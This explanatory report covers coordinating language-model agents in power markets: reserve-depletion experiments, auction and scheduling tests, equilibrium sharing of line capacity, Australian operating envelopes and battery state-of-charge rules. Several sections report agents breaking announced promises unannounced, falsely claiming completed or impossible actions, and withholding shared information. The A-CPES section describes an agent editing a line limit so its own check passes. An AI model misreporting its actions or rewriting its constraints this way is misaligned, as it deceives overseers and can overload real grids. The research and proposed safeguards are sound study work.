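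High prices alone don't show whether a market is short of capacity or leaving capacity unused. In November and December 2024, German prices rose unusually high when there was very little wind and sun. Bundesnetzagentur (2025) reported that almost all the controllable power stations were in use and that it had so far found no signs of manipulation. A higher imbalance price could have brought much of the unused 7,000 MW into service in June 2019, but far less spare capacity was available in late 2024.

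In California, reducing demand was one of the few options left on the evenings of the outages. The state had counted on 1,847 MW from customers paid to cut their use, but more than a third of that was unavailable when CAISO needed it.

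## What experiments with language-model agents have found

The shortages in South Australia, Germany, California and Texas all happened before energy companies used language-model agents. Evidence on how such agents coordinate comes from simulations and software tests, and none of the studies below reports an incident on a working grid or market. Only two of the studies are about energy, and the others involve programming, arranging meetings and simple games.

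### Four households and a shared reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, four language-model agents each run a household. Each household has 7.25 kWh of electricity to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 kWh of which it could do without. It can store the surplus in its own battery, but it is still 2.75 kWh short at night. Together, the four households are 11 kWh short each night, which they can take from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full.

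The reserve refills each day by a rule from fishery economics:

renewal = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets how fast it renews. Like a fish stock, the reserve grows fastest when it is half full. At the lowest r in the main test, 0.611, a reserve of 30 kWh gains 9.17 kWh in a day, one of 10 kWh gains about 5 kWh, and an empty one gains nothing. Heavy use also reduces the reserve's capacity.

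During the day, each agent divides its surplus between its own battery and the reserve. At night, it can switch off some of its demand before using its battery and requesting any energy it still needs from the reserve. If total requests exceed the reserve, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the utility at a high price.

The prompt tells each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. It warns that heavy draws on the reserve will reduce its future capacity for everyone, but contains no instruction to protect the reserve or cooperate. The agents see how full the reserve is and how much it is expected to gain that day. They can't communicate or see one another's requests, and they don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

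The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and changed only r, which sets the most the reserve can gain in a day. The four agents in each run were copies of one model, and each model had ten runs at each value of r. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was at the end of the night, averaged over the run.

| Demand ÷ peak renewal | Peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
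|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents preserved the reserve when renewal could cover their demand, and all three models depleted it when it couldn't. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. In the first 12 rounds, requests averaged 1.21 times peak renewal, or about 11 kWh a night, roughly what the households lacked. The reserve later ran out and stopped renewing, so more than 90% of the expensive utility purchases came in the second half of the run.

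At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeds peak renewal by just under 2 kWh a night, so the households could have closed the gap if each had given up only about half a kilowatt-hour of the 3 kWh it could do without.

### Short-sightedness or an unavoidable tragedy?

In a *tragedy of the commons*, people ruin a shared resource because each gains from taking more while everyone shares the damage. To test whether this explains the empty reserve, the researchers calculated two benchmarks under the same rules. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to keep their combined costs low. In the second, called open access, each household considers only its own costs. Both benchmarks count a kilowatt-hour bought from the utility as twice as bad as one switched off.

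Both benchmarks also require a discount factor, γ, by which a cost is multiplied for each round of delay. At γ = 0.95, a cost ten rounds away counts for 60% of the same cost today, and at γ = 0.90 it counts for 35%.

At γ = 0.95, the planner never let the reserve fall below half full, so the agents could have avoided the depletion. The four selfish households also preserved it, because each would need it later. But at γ = 0.90, the selfish households depleted it by 35.6% and 58.2% at the two higher ratios, almost exactly as Grok-4.3 did. The other two models behaved like slightly more patient households. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result, and the agents seem to have given too little weight to later rounds.

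Whether that was a mistake depends on how long the agents expected the run to last. γ can also stand for the chance of another round, so 0.90 means about ten rounds on average. Selfish households preserve the reserve when γ is at least 0.94, which means an average of about 17 rounds or more. The agents had no information about how many rounds to expect. An agent that manages a real battery should plan for thousands of nights, and its prompt could say so, but the researchers didn't test whether this would help.

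Short-sightedness also explains another result poorly. In a test with faster renewal and higher demand, again at a ratio of 1.2, the agents kept the reserve 63% to 72% below half full on average. Selfish households with γ = 0.90 would have kept it only 19% below half full. The agents may have misunderstood how the reserve renews, and the researchers accept that poor planning or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning reduced Gemini's depletion from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no clear difference to the other two models.

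Two of the three models are small, cheap versions, but Grok-4.3, which isn't sold as one, emptied the reserve soonest. Using copies of one model may also have made matters worse, since copies tend to make the same mistake at the same time. The reserve is artificial too. Solar panels don't produce most when a battery is half full, so the point at which depletion began is a poor guide to real storage. Still, the agents had read a plain warning about overuse and didn't save enough, so a warning in a prompt may be just as weak a safeguard on a real shared line or battery.

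### Running a battery and bidding for grid access

Li, Kim and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral Generative Agents for Power Dispatch and Auction*, compared language-model agents with mathematically rational ones in two simple tasks. They were testing whether the language-model agents could imitate human decisions, so for their purposes departing from the rational benchmark isn't necessarily a fault.

In the first task, GPT-5-mini ran a 10 kWh home battery for 20 days. Each day it could buy 1 kWh, sell 1 kWh or do nothing, and the price was equally likely to be $5 or $10. Energy left over at the end was worth nothing, so the most profitable plan was to sell everything before then. GPT-5-mini mostly did so, even after a one-day blackout on day 10. The researchers then added examples to the prompt showing how a stronger model, o1-preview, had handled the blackout. With these examples, the agent had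 more energy left over at the end under two of the three personalities it was assigned.

This matters to a company that sells the combined output of many home batteries. Suppose it expects 1 kWh from each of 1,000 batteries one evening, but the agents managing 400 of them hold that energy back because of a recent blackout. Each of those agents may be serving its household well, but the company is 400 kWh short.

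The second task was an auction in which two technology firms compete for the right to draw power for their data centres at two sites, A and B. The first firm values A at 4 million and B at 6 million, while the second values A at 8 million and B at 4 million. In each round, a firm must raise the price by a minimum step to displace the leading bidder, who can keep its place without paying more. The auction ends when a round brings no change. In the benchmark, a rational bidder bids the minimum on every site still worth more to it than the price, so the first firm should win B and the second should win A, each for about 4 million.

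The model GPT-OSS-120B played the bidders under three prompts, with 30 runs per prompt. When told to maximise profit in the next round, it stayed close to the benchmark. When told to aim for the highest final profit, it bid more in the early rounds to establish a lead. When given only the rules, it bid highest of all, and in some runs it kept raising its bid after its rival had withdrawn. Its notes show that it was trying to "secure" a site it had already won.

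A firm therefore can't predict how a rival's agent will bid just by knowing which model the agent uses. Li, Kim and Chen didn't limit the local network's capacity, so their auction doesn't test whether such agents would together buy more access than the network could provide.

### Does talking help?

The households might have saved the reserve if they could have agreed on a limit. Most of the evidence on whether communication helps comes from outside energy systems. In the CooperBench tests described earlier, pairs of coding agents did about half as well as a single agent even though they could exchange messages. Khatua and colleagues found that the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

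Some messages were useful. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the pair's edits clashed in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But the agents tended to agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines correctly and still failed because they never discussed what values to use. Two agents that share a battery could make the same mistake if they agree that one will schedule it until 3 pm and the other will take over, but not how much charge should be left at 3 pm.

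The researchers also reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other didn't take this into account. Broken promises accounted for 32% and poor communication for 26%. This weakens the simple remedy for the company with two gas units, having the maintenance agent announce the outage before the auction closes, because the announcement helps only if the bidding agent uses the lower capacity in its calculation.

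Success on a subset of 46 tasks fell as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *AgentWorld* (2026), which tested four models in a simulated world, also found that more communication did not mean better collaboration.

### Promises that agents break or cannot keep

Even a clear message is of little use if the sender doesn't act on it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models publicly announce a move in simple games and then choose one privately. The agents chose a different move from the one they had announced in about 57% of scenarios, and most of the models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. A generator could similarly announce an outage date and then move it to sell power at a high price.

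An agent can also make a promise it has no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A commitment here means a promise rather than a decision that is hard to withdraw. In the basic test, the assistant had no tools and ran only when a user wrote to it, so it couldn't send reminders. Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, nevertheless promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already in 45.9% of their responses. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

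The 45.9% is probably somewhat too high, because the program that checked the responses was stricter than human reviewers. If every doubtful case is counted as harmless, the figure is still at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the answers, including its own.

These were promises to users, but agents could make the same ones to each other. Suppose a maintenance agent tells the bidding agent, "I'll let you know if the repair overruns." If nothing restarts the maintenance agent that evening, no warning arrives, so the bidding agent assumes the unit is back in service and sells its output.

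Giving the models a scheduling tool reduced the failure rate to 14.8%. Excluding replies that asked the user for missing details, the models still didn't call the tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. Telling a model that it couldn't act between messages reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when it had no tools, but made no difference when it had the scheduler. In the basic test, most of the failures disappeared when a program checked each reply and the model rewrote the bad ones. But the same program measured the improvement, so the real gain may be smaller.

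### Agreeing on a time

Arranging a meeting is like arranging maintenance, since several parties with private calendars need compatible dates. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a professor's agent had to find a half-hour slot that suited a group of teaching assistants, each with their own agent. All the agents were honest, and a single agent with access to every calendar could have solved the problem. In one version, every agent used GPT-5.4. In the other version, one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often the agents succeeded in ten runs.

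| How the agents communicated | GPT-5.4 only, 3 assistants | GPT-5.4 only, 5 assistants | With Claude Opus 4.8, 3 assistants | With Claude Opus 4.8, 5 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversations with separate memories | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Private conversations with one memory per agent | 70% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Group chat | 90% | 60% | 90% | 80% |

With separate memories, the professor's agent couldn't see its conversation with one assistant while it wrote to another. The Claude agent tended to start sensibly, by asking everyone when they were free, but it had no way to combine the answers. Some runs ended with assistants booked for different times, so there was no shared meeting even though each booking was possible on its own. When the agent could see all its conversations at once, the success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%.

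The group chat mainly reduced the number of messages, from an average of 237 to 10 with five assistants and GPT-5.4. But agents often replied at the same time without having seen the latest message, and one professor's agent repeatedly asked for information that an assistant had already given. The Claude group did slightly worse in the group chat than with private conversations and one memory, although the difference was only one run out of ten in each column.

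In another test, the professor's agent had to schedule separate meetings with several students. It usually assigned slots in the order students asked and turned later students away, even though moving an earlier meeting would have made room for them. An outage planner that worked this way might refuse a nuclear plant its only possible date because a more flexible gas plant had asked for it first.

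These agents had little reason to hide anything, but competing power companies often have reason to. The results suggest that even honest agents need someone who can see all the constraints together. That may be difficult to arrange when the constraints include rivals' private costs and repair dates.

### Do more capable models coordinate better?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI agents improve, but newer results on CooperBench only partly support this. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 55.5% of the tasks alone and 50.5% in pairs, a much smaller drop than GPT-5's. The pairs also used git, a tool for merging code changes, which may explain part of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 of 47 tasks alone but only 13 in pairs.

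Du and colleagues also found that 183 of the 652 task pairs in the benchmark were faulty. In one, the test required an exact error message that the instructions never mentioned. Leaving these out raised GPT-5.5's scores to 66.3% working alone and 59.1% working in pairs, but a gap remained.

How the agents worked together made a large difference. GPT-5.5 agents in a team with a leader completed 61.8% of all tasks, more than a single agent did. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents that could propose working rules for software to enforce solved 28 of 47 tasks, more than twice as many as ordinary pairs.

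*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found practically no correlation between the general ability of eight models and how well groups of their copies performed a cooperative task, although eight models are too few to rule one out. In each group, ten copies of one model held different pieces of information and needed each other's pieces to complete tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told them all to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%.

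The researchers then automated half of the exchange to find the cause of the failures. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request, which showed that it could do the tasks, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. The agents were withholding information they could have shared at no loss to themselves. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, while explicit instructions helped those that had trouble doing the tasks. An energy company whose forecasting agent leaves requests unanswered could use the same kind of test to choose between these remedies.

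Tests without communication also give little evidence that larger models coordinate better. In one simple game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the small Qwen3-14B found the best strategy and GPT-5.2 did not. Two other models did worse when they reasoned longer, because they more often assumed a convention that their partner didn't share. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that pairs of identical models were often good at choosing the same action, but that open models did poorly when they had to choose different ones. The fifty batteries on one feeder need this second ability, because they are safe only if some charge at a different hour.

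*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its agents had to divide a set of goals among themselves, and five of the seven models settled more than 90% of their conflicts in the first round. The other two, both Llama models, settled 71% and 61%. A company would therefore have to test the agents it plans to use, together and on its own kind of task. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies, made few impossible promises, but it was tested alone, so that result doesn't show how well several copies would share a reserve or agree on a repair date.

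## Giving every agent the same physical limits

The households that drained their shared reserve had all read a warning about overuse. A firmer safeguard than a warning is to build the shared limit into each agent's calculation, so that the agent rules out any decision that would break the limit. To do this, each agent must either have up-to-date knowledge of the others' decisions or have its own share of the limit.

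### A limit that depends on the other agents

So far, agent i has picked its decision xᵢ from its own feasible set Xᵢ and ignored the coupling constraint g ≤ 0. With the constraint included, its problem becomes:

choose xᵢ in Xᵢ to maximise agent i's profit, subject to g(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ 0

Here x₋ᵢ stands for the decisions of all the other agents, which now determine what agent i may do. If one exporter sends 30 MW over a 100 MW line, the other may send up to 70 MW. If the first raises its exports to 60 MW, the other's limit falls to 40 MW.

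A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of decisions in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each agent makes the best decision the limit allows, given what the others do. Rosen (1965) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* that such equilibria exist under certain conditions. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023) explains that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu had considered games in which each player's options depend on the others' choices, and that Rosen dealt with the case where all players share one constraint.

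One of Rosen's conditions is that a mixture of any two allowed plans must also be allowed. Flow limits on a shared line normally meet this condition. A gas unit that must either stay off or produce at least 50 MW does not, because it can produce 0 MW or 50 MW but not the 25 MW halfway between them. With such units, there may be no equilibrium.

Agents may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. If both exporters decide at the same moment and each expects the other to send 20 MW, both send 80 MW and overload the line, even though each accounts for the line's limit.

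### Many ways to share one line

Suppose exporters A and B share the 100 MW line for an hour. When A sends *a* megawatts, its profit on the next megawatt-hour is 40 − 0.5*a* euros. When B sends *b* megawatts, its profit on the next one is 24 − 0.3*b* euros. Each would send 80 MW if it had the line to itself, because it would lose money on every megawatt-hour beyond that.

Any split that fills the line and gives each exporter between 20 and 80 MW is a generalised Nash equilibrium, because neither exporter gains by sending less and neither can send more unless the other reduces its exports. The table compares four of these splits.

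| A sends | B sends | Value of 1 more MW to A | Value of 1 more MW to B | A's profit | B's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 20 MW | €0 | €18 | €1,600 | €420 | €2,020 |
| 57.5 MW | 42.5 MW | €11.25 | €11.25 | €1,473 | €749 | €2,222 |
| 50 MW | 50 MW | €15 | €9 | €1,375 | €825 | €2,200 |
| 20 MW | 80 MW | €30 | €0 | €700 | €960 | €1,660 |

All four are feasible, but the last earns a quarter less than the second. If the exporters book the line in order of arrival, whoever comes first takes 80 MW. If B came first, the result would be the worst in the table.

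In the second row, one more megawatt of line capacity is worth the same to both exporters. This is the *variational equilibrium*, in which all the agents face the same price for the shared limit. Solving 40 − 0.5a = 24 − 0.3b with a + b = 100 gives a = 57.5, b = 42.5 and a price of €11.25 per MWh. This split earns the highest total because at any other, moving capacity to the exporter that values it more would raise the total. At 50 MW each, for example, moving a little capacity from B to A gains A €15 per megawatt and costs B €9.

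*Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis* (2018) calls trading a form of "imperfect coordination" when these prices can differ between agents. It also describes Rosen's version, the *normalised equilibrium*, in which the prices differ by a fixed factor for each agent. A ratio of 5 to 3 between A's price and B's gives the equal split, so choosing the factors means choosing which agent to favour.

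The variational equilibrium also has the practical advantage that exporters can reach it without knowing anything about each other. If each pays €11.25 for every megawatt-hour it sends, A chooses 57.5 MW and B chooses 42.5 MW. This example meets the conditions cited in *A rational decentralized generalized Nash equilibrium seeking for energy markets* (2018), under which there is only one variational equilibrium. But somebody has to find the price first, for example through repeated offers and replies.

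Who should get the money is a separate question from efficiency. Together, the two exporters would pay €1,125 for the line, leaving B with only €271. Suppose instead that each starts with a right to 50 MW and can sell part of it. A buys 7.5 MW from B at €11.25 per megawatt, or about €84. A then has €1,389 and B has €833. Both earn more than under the equal split, and the line carries the most profitable mix.

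In this example, neither exporter's sales affect the other's profit. If both sold into the same small market, each would lower the price the other received, and the exporters might no longer earn the highest total profit at the variational equilibrium. *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) notes that variational equilibria are easier to compute than other equilibria but do not always have a clear advantage over them.

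### Fixed quotas and safety margins

The simplest way to divide a limit is to give each agent a fixed quota, like the 50 MW cap on each wind farm in the earlier example. With these quotas, A and B together earn only about €22 an hour less than the best total. But if B's plant is out of service, A earns €1,375 instead of €1,600. *A rational decentralized generalized Nash equilibrium seeking for energy markets* makes the same point about grid limits in general, that a limit on the group can achieve a better total result than separate limits on each member.

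A network company also usually keeps a safety margin for uncertainties such as how much power other customers will send or how much the line can carry on a hot day. If it offers A and B only 90 of the 100 MW, the exporters lose about €122 an hour even if they divide the 90 MW in the best way. A fixed quota needs a margin large enough for the worst hour of the year, and the exporters pay for that margin in all the other hours.

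Quotas can also prevent the rush of fifty batteries to the same cheap hour. A limit of 1.2 MW per battery would keep them within the feeder's 60 MW. Each would charge 1.2 MWh at 3 am and the remaining 0.8 MWh at 4 am, at an extra cost of €1.60. The total of €80 is less than the €100 it would cost to make half of them wait, and no agent has to predict what the others will do. The limit works only if the batteries can charge at partial power.

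### Operating envelopes in Australia

Rooftop solar panels have made fixed quotas wasteful in Australia. Homes use electricity at different times, but all the panels in a neighbourhood tend to export at full power around midday. To protect the local wires, network companies plan for the worst case, typically a mild, sunny spring day, and set each customer an export limit that applies for the life of the panels. These limits were once 5 to 10 kW, but the Victorian network company AusNet has cut some to zero in congested parts of its network.

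A *dynamic operating envelope* is a limit on a customer's exports or imports that the network company recalculates as conditions change. SA Power Networks, which runs the local network in South Australia, and AusNet tested flexible export limits with real customers from September 2021 to June 2023. In South Australia, customers in congested areas could choose between a fixed limit of 1.5 kW per phase and a flexible one of 1.5 to 10 kW. (A phase is one of the one to three live wires that supply a building.)

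According to SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023), the flexible limit was 10 kW or the system's full capacity 99.4% of the time on average, and lower for the remaining hours, about 53 a year. The fixed limit would have restricted these customers all year to deal with a problem that arose only in those hours. In Victoria, flexible limits let participants export an extra 154.62 MWh. A 400 MW gas unit produces that much in 23 minutes, so the trial shows that the method works for individual homes but does not yet show how much it could add to a whole grid.

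Flexible limits also need equipment that can receive them. Only 36% of South Australian customers chose the flexible option during the trial, when few suppliers sold compatible equipment. After the state required new systems to be compatible, more than 85% chose it.

### Which homes get the capacity?

Project EDGE, a larger Australian trial, looked more closely at how to divide the capacity. According to AEMO's *Project EDGE infographic*, it involved more than 320 customers and 3.5 MW of flexible equipment, managed by four *aggregators*, companies that control many customers' devices together. The field trial ran for 333 days.

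AEMO's *Project EDGE Final Report* (2023) illustrates the choice with four houses on one line, where those nearest the transformer can export most easily. The University of Melbourne compared several rules for setting the limits, and the table shows the two extremes.

| House, from nearest to farthest | Could export | Limit that maximises total exports | Equal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kW | 10 kW | 3.25 kW |
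| 2 | 3 kW | 3 kW | 3.25 kW |
| 3 | 7 kW | 6 kW | 3.25 kW |
| 4 | 5 kW | 0 kW | 3.25 kW |
| Total exports | 25 kW | 19 kW | 12.75 kW |

The equal limit has to suit the most constrained house, and house 2 can't use all of its share. Together, the four houses export a third less than they could.

AEMO calls the rule that maximises exports the fairest for all consumers, because more cheap solar power lowers everyone's bills, including those of people without panels. But house 4 has paid for 5 kW of equipment and exports nothing in the congested hours. Deakin University's research for the project found that people tend to judge a policy's fairness by how it affects their own household, so house 4 would probably disagree. Letting customers trade their shares, as A and B did, might satisfy both aims. AEMO mentions such a secondary market but did not test one.

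The network company also has to work out how much capacity is available. AusNet's more accurate method uses a detailed model of the local wires and forecasts of voltage and demand. Its simpler method uses four weeks of smart-meter data to estimate the capacity available with 98% confidence. Detailed models are expensive, so about 90% of the trial's envelopes came from the simpler method. AEMO warns that simple methods need testing because they may allocate too much capacity, in which case customers can overload the network even if each one stays within its limit.

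Recent forecasts help reduce the margin. AEMO's *Dynamic Operating Envelopes* describes a study in which envelopes based on forecasts made 30 minutes ahead performed better than those based on forecasts from earlier in the day or the day before. To use more recent forecasts, the network company has to calculate and send limits more often.

Another way to waste less capacity is to give it to those who plan to use it. Project EDGE considered setting limits according to aggregators' bids, but an aggregator could exaggerate its plans to get a larger share. Another trial, Project Converge, developed "shaped" envelopes that take aggregators' offers and preferences into account. According to ARENA, Australia's renewable energy agency, the shaped envelopes reduced network congestion more than ordinary dynamic envelopes.

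Envelopes don't create new capacity, so each home's limit has to fall as more homes install solar panels. At some point the network company has to build more lines.

### One battery sold twice

A battery's *state of charge*, the energy it holds at a given moment, links its sales in different hours.

Suppose a fully charged battery can deliver 40 MW and holds 40 MWh. One agent sells 40 MW of the battery's output from 6 to 7 pm. Another sells 40 MW of reserve from 7 to 8 pm, promising to deliver for up to an hour if the system operator calls. Together the sales may require 80 MWh, even though each is within the battery's power limit and they don't overlap in time. The battery is empty by 7 pm and can't supply the reserve, but nobody may notice if the operator doesn't call on it that evening.

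To prevent this, an operator can require that

state of charge ≥ energy already sold + reserve sold × required duration

How much power the battery can offer for a service depends partly on how long it must be able to sustain it. ERCOT's *Energy Storage Resources* (2026), a training course for companies in the Texas market, lists 30 minutes for regulation (the continuous correction of small imbalances), one hour for contingency reserve, and four hours for a slower reserve called non-spin. With 40 MWh, the battery can offer 40 MW of regulation or contingency reserve but only 10 MW of non-spin.

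ERCOT's software sets each battery's output and reserves every five minutes, and both must be possible given the battery's charge and these durations. ERCOT also checks plans beforehand. In one example from the course, a company has sold 40 MW of contingency reserve from a battery like the one above. The company plans to start the hour with 40 MWh in the battery and end with 10 MWh, and ERCOT assumes it will use half the reserve.

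The battery therefore has to deliver 30 MWh during the hour, and its ordinary output and reserve together cannot exceed 40 MW. The combination that fits is 20 MW of ordinary output and 20 MW of reserve, half of which ERCOT expects to use (20 + 10 = 30 MWh). The company has promised 40 MW of reserve, so it is 20 MW short. Companies that are short help pay for any extra power stations ERCOT has to start.

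In another example, a battery plans to charge at 40 MW while also offering 40 MW of reserve, which it would provide by stopping the charge. The battery can physically do both, but the company hasn't bought the energy for charging, so ERCOT counts the company as 40 MW short.

### How cautious should the rules be?

ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2025) recommended raising the duration for regulation from 15 to 30 minutes so that the grid could stay balanced if the software that sends the five-minute instructions failed. Longer duration requirements cost battery owners revenue. If non-spin calls usually lasted only an hour, for example, the four-hour rule would keep the 40 MWh battery from selling 30 MW that it could nearly always deliver.

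Utility Dive reported that at least two Texas operators voted against the four-hour requirement. In Canary Media's *Texas' energy market redesign could leave battery developers in limbo*, Aaron Zubaty, who runs the storage company Eolian, said that the charge rules and the new market's unpredictable switching between energy and reserves could make it harder for batteries to compete. Eolian stopped offering reserves from some of its batteries in the day-ahead market when the redesign took effect in December 2025. A rule meant to make reserves more reliable can therefore also reduce the amount offered.

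California has relied on batteries even more heavily for balancing. They supplied 84% of its regulation in 2024, according to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). A battery there must hold enough charge to provide its reserves for an hour in the day-ahead market and for 30 minutes in real time. If it falls short, CAISO tries to recharge it. If that fails, CAISO cancels the award and must find a replacement, which may be expensive or unavailable.

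These rules did not prevent all failures. CAISO told the federal energy regulator, FERC, that batteries had persistently failed to meet their reserve obligations (FERC, *Order on Tariff Revisions*, 2023). FERC accepted a rule requiring owners to submit energy bids in the opposite direction for at least half of the reserve they have sold. For example, a battery that has sold 20 MW of upward regulation must also offer to charge at 10 MW or more, so that the market can refill it. CAISO chose one half after analysing 35,000 records of how regulation had changed batteries' charge.

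CAISO's software had also been calculating batteries' charge from ordinary energy sales alone. But a battery that provides regulation receives a new signal every four seconds, and its charge drifts as it responds. A battery could therefore win regulation for several hours in a row and then become unable to respond, as CAISO's *Energy Storage Enhancements State of Charge Implementation Update* (2023) describes. Since November 2023, another constraint has counted a percentage of each regulation award as energy used. At 20%, for instance, 20 MW of upward regulation for an hour would count as 4 MWh. CAISO updates the percentages every quarter from past use, so they can still be wrong on an unusual day.

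The check also depends on the starting charge, which the battery's owner estimates a day ahead. *DMM Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2025), from CAISO's market monitor, notes that some owners submit unlikely estimates and others submit none, in which case the software assumes zero. Owners have little incentive to be accurate. In November 2025, the monitor was still discussing batteries that had to buy back day-ahead sales because they lacked the charge to deliver them. Some received compensation that the monitor considered unwarranted.

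### A ledger of physical commitments

ERCOT and CAISO can each check what a battery has sold in their own market, but they may not know that the battery's owner has also promised the energy to a local network company or to a factory as backup. AI agents could make such double promises more common by delegating tasks to other agents. Suppose a company's agent delegates a group of home batteries to a second agent. The first promises the system operator 10 MW of reserve from the batteries, and the second promises 10 MW from them to the local network company. The two sets of records add up to 20 MW, but the batteries can supply only 10 MW.

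Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, include this among eight ways they expect AI agents in energy systems to fail. They propose a "physical resource commitment ledger" that ties every promise to a specific physical quantity that no other promise can use. It would also cover different forms of energy, since a plant that supplies both heat and electricity can promise the same capacity in two markets. For the 40 MWh battery, a ledger might show 20 MWh sold as energy and 10 MWh held for reserve. A request from any agent for another 15 MWh would then fail.

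Zhang and colleagues also list the danger that an agent changes a limit to make its problem solvable. Suppose an agent has to schedule 110 MW of contracts on a 100 MW line. No schedule fits, so the agent raises the limit in its model to 110 MW and the solver finds one. A check that uses the same model will miss the violation, because it compares the schedule with the altered limit. They argue that this differs from an ordinary violation by a trained control program, which can choose a bad action but can't rewrite the problem.

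A power system can exceed some limits for a short time. In South Australia, AEMO had 30 minutes to bring the flow on Murraylink back below its limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose listing in advance which limits an agent may relax, and having a separate safety layer review the problem before the agent's solution takes effect. In the line example, the layer would compare the 110 MW with a limit that the agent can't edit.

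Zhang and colleagues report no field test of the A-CPES framework. They present the eight failures as predictions because the few existing prototypes of such agents run on simulators. The ledger's designers would also have to settle questions that ERCOT and CAISO are still working on. Setting aside enough energy for the longest possible call on every reserve would waste capacity, as a cautious quota does, but if the ledger set aside only the expected use, several calls at once could still empty the battery. Every market and private buyer would also have to record its contracts in the same place, which competing firms may not want to do.

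## Protocols for agreeing on a plan before committing

A ledger can reject a promise that exceeds the energy in a battery, but the agents still have to decide which of them gets the energy. They can do this with a *protocol*, a set of rules for who sends which message, when the exchange ends and what happens if a message doesn't arrive. The order of decisions matters because some, such as accepting a bid, are much harder to undo than others.

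### Deciding in a fixed order

In the simplest protocol, the agents decide one after another and treat all earlier decisions as fixed. At the company with two gas units, the maintenance agent goes first, because outage decisions are the hardest to change. It announces that one unit will be out tomorrow. The forecasting agent goes second, since a wind farm's output depends on which turbines are in service, and sends its forecast of 60 MW. The bidding agent adds the 100 MW from the remaining gas unit and offers 160 MW. The protocol ends after one pass, so the agents can't keep reversing their decisions in response to each other.

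However, the maintenance agent decides without knowing what the outage costs the company in lost sales. As in the earlier example, it goes ahead even when the price is above €87.50 per MWh and the company would earn more by postponing the work. Letting the bidding agent go first doesn't solve this, because that agent would sell 240 MW and force a postponement even when the price is below €87.50.

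A single reply from the bidding agent can fix the problem. Before the outage becomes final, the bidding agent reports what the lost capacity is worth, and the maintenance agent postpones the work if that value exceeds the €3,000 cost of waiting.

The messages also have to contain everything the next agent needs. Reid and colleagues recommend *structured handoffs*, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. In their example, an employee asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without saying where the employee lives. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would have found the departure airport field empty and asked for the missing information before booking.

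An outage notice such as "one gas unit is going in for service tomorrow" doesn't give a return time, so a bidding agent might guess that the unit will be back for the evening peak. A form could require the unit's name, the start and end of the outage, the remaining capacity and the time of the last check.

Two agents can still read the same field differently. One may take "available" to mean that a turbine works, while the other takes it to mean that the turbine also has gas to burn. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend an agreed vocabulary when agents belong to different organisations.

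### Reserving first and confirming later

When agents commit in a fixed order, the first commits before the others have answered. Databases face a similar problem when a bank transfer changes accounts on two computers, because either both changes must happen or neither. Many databases use *two-phase commit* for this. In the first phase, a coordinator asks each computer whether it can make its change, and any computer that answers yes sets aside what it needs. In the second phase, the coordinator tells them all to go ahead if every answer was yes, and otherwise tells them all to cancel.

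Suppose the company expects a price of €100 and considers postponing the service and selling 240 MW. Bidding closes at noon.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The coordinator sends the plan to the three agents and asks them to hold their parts of it until 11:30 |
| 10:05 | The maintenance agent agrees to keep both gas units in service |
| 10:06 | The forecasting agent confirms 60 MW of wind and agrees to report any change |
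| 10:07 | The bidding agent drafts an order for 240 MW but doesn't submit it |
| 10:10 | The coordinator checks that 260 MW of capacity covers the 240 MW sale and confirms the postponement |
| 10:12 | The maintenance agent cancels the crew and reports that it has done so |
| 10:13 | The coordinator tells the bidding agent to submit the order |

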